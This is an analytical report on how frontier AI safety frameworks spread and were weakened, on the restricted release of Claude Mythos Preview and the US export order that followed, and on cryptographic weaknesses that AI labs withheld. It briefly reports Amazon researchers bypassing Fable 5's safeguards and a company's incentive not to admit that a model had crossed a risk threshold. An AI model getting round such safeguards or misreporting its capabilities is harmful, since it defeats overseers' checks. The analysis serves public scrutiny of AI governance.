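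This protection depends on tests that give clear answers and on the company leaving the condition alone when it is about to become burdensome. Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results, and its board could change the policy after consulting a trust that oversees the company. But Anthropic had to publish any change before acting on it, so outsiders could at least see what had changed.

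### Who copied it, and what they kept

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the approach in 2023, when the group was called ARC Evals, and advised Anthropic on its version. That autumn, the British government was urging companies to adopt similar policies. In its response to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt them.

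OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging both. It probably did, but METR and the British government were promoting the same idea, so nobody can say how much Anthropic's example contributed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way such practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He has a motive to believe this, but if he is right, competition for staff could spread a framework to companies that do not share the reason for it, because they only need something recruits will admire.

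METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three documents and found that all three companies had committed to testing for severe risks and adopting safeguards to match. They differed more on what would happen if the safeguards were not ready.

| Document | If safeguards fall short | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic |
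| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | OpenAI does not release the model | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2024 | The company may put release or development on hold | Google DeepMind |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | In extreme cases, the company does not develop or release the model | The company |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | The company does not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
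| California's SB 53, 2025 | The company must follow and explain its own framework | The state's attorney general, through fines |

At a summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the Seoul commitments, promising to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a framework. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu, and two more, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower. Writing the document was the easiest part of the promise, and about 60 per cent of the signatories did it.

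The EU code still provides for stopping a release, and it adds an outside authority. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

SB 53 dropped the requirement to withhold a model once it has a particular ability. It instead requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and justify any important change within 30 days. A developer whose framework allows a risky release can therefore comply by explaining the release. The law does cover much smaller disasters than Anthropic's policy did, starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

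The law may also have separated what companies promise from what a state can enforce. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code. It kept a separate Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Regulators will probably find it easier to hold companies to the compliance documents than to the more ambitious voluntary ones.

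### An exception for careless rivals

In October 2024 Anthropic widened its emergency exception. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote now allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether others did the same.

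OpenAI followed with its own exception in April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would still keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". No company has said that it copied the exception from another, but all three of the original frameworks had one within seven months.

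Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. It also reported that OpenAI had made its mandatory testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Disinformation, the danger OpenAI had cited when it withheld GPT-2, was no longer a risk that could stop a release.

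There is a real argument for the exception, because the first part of the test for drift is whether people could get an equivalent elsewhere. The 2023 policy deliberately ignored rivals' models, and the exceptions made them relevant again. But each company's restraint also helps keep the others restrained. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. If one such release frees the other companies from their promises, the chance that any given company's promise no longer holds rises from 10 per cent to about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5). OpenAI's conditions make its clause less permissive than this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

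### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic had already adjusted its thresholds and safeguards several times. In October 2024 it decided that early signs of self-copying no longer justified level 3 safeguards, only more tests. In May 2025, the month it first applied those safeguards to a model, it stopped requiring its level 3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), few employees could steal a model, and misuse was more likely to come from users who got around its safeguards. These reasons concerned the danger itself, but a company has a strong incentive to find such reasons just before a standard takes effect.

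The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. It divided its old requirements into things it would do regardless of its competitors and recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and might lower them if others were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

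Anthropic gave several reasons. If it paused while less careful companies went ahead, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The tests had also been less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Some of the strongest security measures might also be impossible without government help, and governments had been slow to act.

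Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean expensive safeguards or a halt. The new policy makes an honest admission easier, but also makes it matter less.

In exchange, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

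Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. The critics are right that Anthropic presented its promise to pause as firmer than it was, though defenders could point to the exception in the footnote. In 2023 Anthropic called the promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

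Williams and Freund, who had already thought a pause unlikely, were at first rather negative but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own without adding the new reports.

This is the reverse of drift, because Anthropic gave up the practice but kept the reason for it and promised to publish more about that reason.

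The rewrite also removed a reference to cyber operations, which the earlier policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. Less than two months later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for that danger, which shows that a company may withhold a model for reasons that are not in its framework.

OpenAI's framework had a cybersecurity threshold. In August 2026, as OpenAI's Astra model approached the highest level, Critical, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework and that new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical and needed stronger safeguards. The timing of the revision invites suspicion, but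 OpenAI applied the threshold to its own model and accepted a considerable expense.

### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

One of the remaining thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, bigger computers and better methods normally increase effective compute ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate would mean two years' growth in one, or an 81-fold increase. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to define precisely.

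In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. But in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) quotes the private version of the same report as saying that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of Anthropic's figures, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

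On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Four days earlier, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) had concluded from METR's published findings that the company had already crossed it.

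Acting on a forecast makes sense here because test results arrive only after the research that produced the improvement. But outsiders have little evidence to check a forecast against. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. That is a plausible safety reason, but a company that wanted only to protect its lead would redact the same information.

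If a model meets the threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping thorough records of its AI development, searching them for security threats, improving its tests and getting outside reviews of its reports. It must delay the model only in limited cases. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but cannot yet make a strong argument that its own is safe. Another is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Under the 2023 policy, missing safeguards alone would have required a delay.

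Later that month Anthropic nevertheless postponed training its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models, steps that Amodei described as voluntary. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also proposed a law to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improved to match. This is close to the rule that Anthropic adopted in 2023 and abandoned in February 2026, mainly because competitors might not do the same. A law would bind the competitors within its jurisdiction.

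## How did the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview spread?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would give only to selected organisations. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic wanted defenders to use it first. By the autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI were selling models with safeguards against their use for hacking to the public, and giving vetted users versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI had begun vetting users two months before Anthropic's announcement, so it did not copy that practice from the Mythos release. The US government also intervened in both companies' releases in June.

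| Date in 2026 | Release decision | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 14 April | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users | OpenAI |
| 7 May | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI, after talks with officials and companies |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic, after testing with the government |
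| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both models from all users | The US government, by order |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations | The US government, by approval and request |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | Anthropic, after the government lifted its order |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three levels of vetted access | Anthropic |
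| 30 November | Anthropic announces a pause in general releases of new frontier models | Anthropic |

### What Anthropic restricted, and why

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that gave organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The twelve launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that was 27 years old in an operating system known for its security.

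Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and feared that some would release them carelessly. The restriction would give defenders time to fix as much as they could before that happened. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many developers would have such models within six to 12 months.

This is a better reason for delay than OpenAI had with GPT-2 in 2019. Programmers can fix a software flaw once they know about it, but there was no similar fix for people's trust in fluent text. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* also points out that Anthropic supported its decision with specific flaws, whereas the harms OpenAI feared never happened.

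Anthropic withheld both the model and details of the flaws. It handled the flaws through ordinary coordinated disclosure, and at first published details only of some that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that kept the details secret but would let Anthropic prove later what it had known.

Fixing those flaws would not make the model safe to release, because it could keep finding new ones. Anthropic therefore planned to hold back general release until it had better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, which it would try first on a weaker model. Anthropic itself would decide when the safeguards were good enough.

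### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

OpenAI had already announced a similar programme on 5 February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) described a trial of special access for people who defend computer systems. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded the programme and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse fewer security requests. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described this as OpenAI's answer to Mythos, though he admitted he had missed the February programme.

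OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised Anthropic's approach. The Decoder had suggested that the release of OpenAI's next major model, code-named Spud, would show whether Anthropic's restraint was becoming a norm. OpenAI released that model to the public on 23 April as GPT-5.5. Two weeks later it released a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted defenders.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get fewer refusals when they review code, analyse malware or check patches. A smaller group, which has to pass stricter checks, gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for more sensitive work, such as testing an organisation's defences with its permission. OpenAI said it intended this version to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable.

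OpenAI did not copy the most demanding part of Anthropic's decision, which was to keep its strongest model from the public. It released its own strongest model publicly and restricted a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's announcement may have led OpenAI to expand its programme sooner or publicise it more. But OpenAI said that conversations with federal and state officials and major companies had also informed its approach, and it would probably have done something similar anyway.

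In June, Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a weaker model would answer if a Fable 5 user asked for help with cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic need not have taken this idea from OpenAI either, since its April announcement had already mentioned the safeguards and a way for security professionals to apply for exemptions. Attackers and defenders often make the same requests, so both companies had an obvious reason to check who was asking.

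The release of Fable 5 also shows how much discretion Anthropic had over its own condition for a general release. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built the robust safeguards such a release would need. It released Fable 5 a week later. The release can be reconciled with that statement, because Anthropic had been looking for safeguards that were precise as well as strong, and it set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests too. Still, outsiders could not have predicted from the April announcement that Anthropic would consider such imprecise safeguards good enough.

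### The export-control order of June

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone.

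The order used the same idea as the deemed export rule that once troubled university cryptographers. The letter that later withdrew the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, mentions deemed exports by name.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws.

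If Anthropic's evaluations were sound, the order failed the first part of the test for drift, because the foreigners it excluded could get the same help elsewhere. American officials had made a similar mistake when they restricted encryption software that people could get abroad. But this account comes from the company the order harmed. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so officials may have had evidence Anthropic did not know about.

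Capability alone does not explain why the government acted against Anthropic. On 22 June OpenAI introduced an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), it scored 85.6 per cent on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. Yet the government let OpenAI go ahead, and neither the White House nor OpenAI would tell Axios why. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users cannot fully explain the difference, because Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 and the order still covered it.

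The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models four days later. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the government lifted them after Anthropic agreed to conditions. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. The company promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious misuse, and to supply computing power for government tests.

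Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, but by July the government had a role in its future releases. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent process and applied it equally to all leading developers, but the June order did not meet that standard.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, announced on 26 June, came closest to Anthropic's April decision. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model to only about 20 government-approved organisations. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that on the same day the government allowed roughly 100 companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5.

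DiMaggio and Powell would call this coercive pressure, even though the government asked OpenAI rather than ordering it. OpenAI had just seen officials force a competitor to withdraw its two newest models, so it had a strong reason to agree. OpenAI called the limit temporary and said it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. Thirteen days later, it released GPT-5.6 to the public.

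Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for evidence of a norm in the excuses people make when they break it. OpenAI felt the need to explain why it was withholding a model, which suggests that it still considered general release normal.

### Later models and the November pause

General release was still the usual way to launch a leading model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public although it had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 were also on general release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a model called GPT-6 Cyber in its test results, so OpenAI appears to have kept making separate versions for security work.

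Anthropic also kept its two versions. In November the public could use Fable 5.2, while vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards. Since 6 October Anthropic had offered security teams three levels of access, and it moved Project Glasswing's members into one of them. The initial head start for selected organisations had become a standing programme that others could apply to join.

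Anthropic also extended vetted access to life scientists, but the original rationale doesn't apply to them. A software company with early access can repair its products before attackers get a similar model, but biologists have no comparable way to remove people's vulnerability to a disease. Vetting instead lets legitimate researchers do work that the public safeguards would block. This reason is sensible, but it provides no end point for the restriction, since the public version will presumably need those safeguards as long as the danger exists.

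On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, the same condition it had set for Mythos-class models in April. He said no incident had prompted the new precautions. Unlike the withdrawal in June, the pause was Anthropic's own decision. OpenAI and Google had already put their strongest models on general release, so Anthropic was not following its main competitors.

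### Did defenders use the time?

The case for Project Glasswing depends on whether its members fixed flaws before attackers could exploit them. Thomas Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using the public registers where companies and researchers record software flaws. It compares 13 organisations (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic had barred from its models since September 2025. The main comparison covers the six months before the launch and the six months after. If the two groups' disclosures of flaws would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth among the 13 shows the effect of access.

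On this measure, access raised disclosures by about 120 per cent. The 13 organisations had each disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month, and access added about 36 more. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times the expected number. Mosk found no such effect when he repeated the comparison for the previous year.

The organisations were also finding new flaws, not just publishing old reports. Each organisation's own staff found about 32 flaws a month, up from 4. The typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, whereas clearing a backlog would have increased it. Software makers fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before.

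The size of the effect is less certain. Mosk also compared the 13 organisations with Chinese and Russian companies together and got almost the same result, but the Russian companies contributed only ten flaws. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the comparison with Chinese companies, which are smaller on average and follow different disclosure rules. Compared with 26 large companies from other countries, the increase was only about 40 per cent, with weaker statistical evidence. That comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The shorter period may partly explain the smaller increase, since the gap with Chinese companies was also smaller in the first two months.

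Project Glasswing also gave its members free use of the model and a reason to look for flaws. Some of the increase may have come from members searching harder, so the study measures the effect of the whole programme, not just the model's ability.

The evidence on attacks is weaker still. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the organisations' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. But the share can fall without anyone preventing an attack, because it also falls when the organisations disclose more flaws. Before the launch, the 13 organisations together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7 per cent, within three months. If the organisations disclose 850 a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.8 per cent.

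The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large companies outside China, and Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". His figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change either way. They offer some reassurance that disclosing so many flaws did not help attackers much. Any preventive effect might take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of those six months' attacks before the launch.

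Fixing flaws may have been harder than finding them. By early June Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, while the 13 organisations made about 470 extra disclosures a month, based on Mosk's estimate. At that rate they would need about 21 months to disclose 10,000, well beyond the six to 12 months in which Anthropic expected many competitors to catch up. The comparison is rough because about 50 organisations had access then, but Anthropic also said that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Customers also have to install a patch once a company issues it, and Mosk could not observe whether they did.

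### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers can get an equally capable model. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models attempted a simulated attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, completed it in two. This difference is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better, because two models that each succeeded 25 per cent of the time would differ by at least one success in about 79 per cent of such comparisons.

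Mythos Preview had a clearer lead on other tests. Mosk cites a US government body's test of how well models turn flaws into working attacks, on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and a leading Chinese model scored 21.4. He also cites an academic test on 898 real flaws, in which Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. Both tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, not how well it finds them. Mosk's results suggest that members of Project Glasswing did find many more flaws, but cannot show how many they would have found with another model and the same effort.

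In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* that the company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. By June, he was arguing in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* that others had largely matched Mythos by combining cheaper models with better software to direct them. He expected other leading models to be at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year behind, so banning one model could only delay the problem.

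Schneier's argument is stronger against a long restriction than against a short one. Reproducing a published example is easier than finding a flaw for the first time, because people already know there is something to find. A rival model ends the head start only if attackers can use its abilities, and the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against that. A delay of a few months would have been little use for GPT-2, but it is long enough to fix many software flaws. Schneier accepted that a delay could help if people used it well, but doubted that governments and companies could cooperate enough to do so.

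### Was it marketing?

Schneier called Anthropic's announcement "obviously self-serving", and the company did gain from it. The warning advertised the model, as with GPT-2, and Anthropic planned to charge participants once their free use ran out. In April, Schneier had also complained that the public saw the model's successes but not how often it reported flaws that did not exist. Without that figure, outsiders could not tell how much skilled work was still needed to use its findings.

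Willison, who had no access to the model, agreed that such a warning is "a great way to build buzz" but thought the caution was probably justified. He found the risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

The later evidence mostly supports Willison. An independent government test confirmed that the model had unusual abilities, and Mosk found a large increase in disclosures by the organisations that could use it. Anthropic may still have wanted the publicity. It could have answered much of the criticism by publishing the model's false alarm rate, which would have helped others judge its decision without revealing any of the flaws the model had found.

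### Who was left out?

By choosing who could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic also decided whose software would get the extra protection first. All the launch partners were headquartered in the United States. Schneier accepted that the makers of widely used software were a sensible place to start, but worried about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks. An attacker who understood such a system might get more out of the model than Anthropic's own engineers could. He wanted academics and specialists in those fields to have access too.

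Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raised a different concern, that restricting the model concentrated both power and risk. Anthropic now knew how to attack much of the world's software, which gave thieves a stronger reason to steal its model. The company acknowledged part of this problem in April, when it suggested that an independent body might be best placed to do such work in the longer term, but in November it was still running its own vetting programmes.

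In June Anthropic widened access by inviting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Mosk also found that some of the benefit spread to companies outside the programme. After the launch, independent researchers who had previously studied only the members' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many in software from other companies outside China. The numbers were small, however. Researchers who had concentrated on members' software each reported about one fewer flaw in it every two years.

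Chinese and Russian companies could not join. Anthropic had excluded them before it built Mythos Preview, but the model meant that exclusion put them at a greater disadvantage. Mosk compares the effect to that of an export control, except that a private company imposed it. Because companies such as Lenovo and Huawei also sell their products abroad, their foreign customers may be using software that has missed the extra scrutiny.

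## Why are the cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026 being withheld?

The members of Project Glasswing looked for mistakes in particular programs, which their makers could patch. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each company's researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). No patch can repair the mathematics, so the remedy is to replace the affected algorithms.

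The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. It is too early to know whether other laboratories will follow this example.

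### The official notices

The public first heard of the discoveries from the government. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes part of the notice, in which the agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. The same day, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices issued a joint statement. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

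The two messages can both be right, because replacing cryptography takes years. Under an executive order of June 2026, federal agencies have until 2035 to finish, but their most important systems must switch by 2030 for key agreement and by 2031 for digital signatures.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that it was new and valid, and that the NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect that criminals could use the discovery. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations should switch their highest-priority systems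 by the end of 2030.

Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the NSA's call on the day it appeared. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning was "quite rare." Without details, people speculated, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

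The joint statement was partly an attempt to repair this. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their 5 December publications to calm the public. The companies also had less left to hide by then, because the Financial Times had reported their role two days earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

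### Attacks that Anthropic did publish

Anthropic had published other attacks on cryptography earlier in the year. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two that the company's researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked on a reduced version of the Advanced Encryption Standard that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the real cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

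On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the post-quantum standards. This research is unrelated to the withheld findings, but it came out two days before the NSA's notice, and many people confused the two. Anthropic had already given the results to the government and to several outside cryptographers, who belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported the group's launch on 29 November. CIRG has 21 members and advises on how to disclose a break and whom to tell.

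The cryptographers had two weeks to study the results before CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared alongside them. They found that the attack would require a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks on these standards are already impractical, and the new one is much slower. Its importance is theoretical, because it implies that scaling the standards up in a certain way would add less security than cryptographers had believed. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

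Although the lattice results concerned standards already in use, Anthropic published them because nobody could carry out the attack. It withheld the other findings even though it says they are no immediate threat either. Anthropic probably thought that publishing those would bring a real attack closer, but neither company has explained how it decides which findings to withhold. A laboratory that wanted to follow their example would know that some attacks should stay secret but have little guidance on which ones.

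### The appeal to open research

Since the disputes of the 1970s, cryptographers have expected one another to publish attacks, and they trust the ciphers that survive. The companies appealed to this tradition in their statement, calling it "best practice" to test their models on cryptography because systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

This is a good argument for looking for weaknesses but not for keeping the results secret, because an attempt to break a cipher gives outsiders a reason to trust or abandon it only if they learn what happened. The companies' separate argument, that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, does support withholding the methods. It comes from coordinated disclosure in software security.

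They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before the joint statement, calls responsible disclosure essential for discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess and fix the problem. But Goldwasser opposes slowing legitimate research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

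Goldwasser disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography. Her distinction is still sound, and the companies represented her view of research fairly. But her reason for opposing a slowdown also limits what secrecy can achieve. If adversaries can make the same discoveries themselves, withholding the methods gains time only until they do.

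Other specialists disagreed about how to treat the warnings. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson wrote in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026) that the NSA had drawn attention to preparations he had been urging for months. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian, however, complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that academic cryptographers had stayed largely silent about the private findings, leaving the public to work from hints. He understood that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to the most significant event of their careers if they spoke. This keeps the people best able to judge whether the secrecy is justified from discussing it publicly.

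In its assessment of the lattice results, CIRG had urged AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had put into each. Such reports would help cryptographers decide which systems to trust. But a complete list of the systems that resisted would reveal the weak ones by elimination, so the companies could publish only part of it while the weaknesses remain secret.

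### How it compares with the review of 1981

The NSA has again read cryptographic results before the public could, as it did under the voluntary review that began in 1981, but on quite different terms.

| Part of the decision | Voluntary review, 1981 | Joint decision, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is withheld | Any passages or papers that the NSA persuaded authors to hold back | The methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates |
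| From whom | The public | Everyone except the companies, the US government and those they brief |
| Why | To protect American intelligence gathering and the government's own ciphers | To give defenders time to switch |
| Until when | The NSA could request a delay, and the author could refuse | The companies have announced no end date or condition |
| Who decides | The author, who could appeal to a committee of five | The companies, in consultation with the government |

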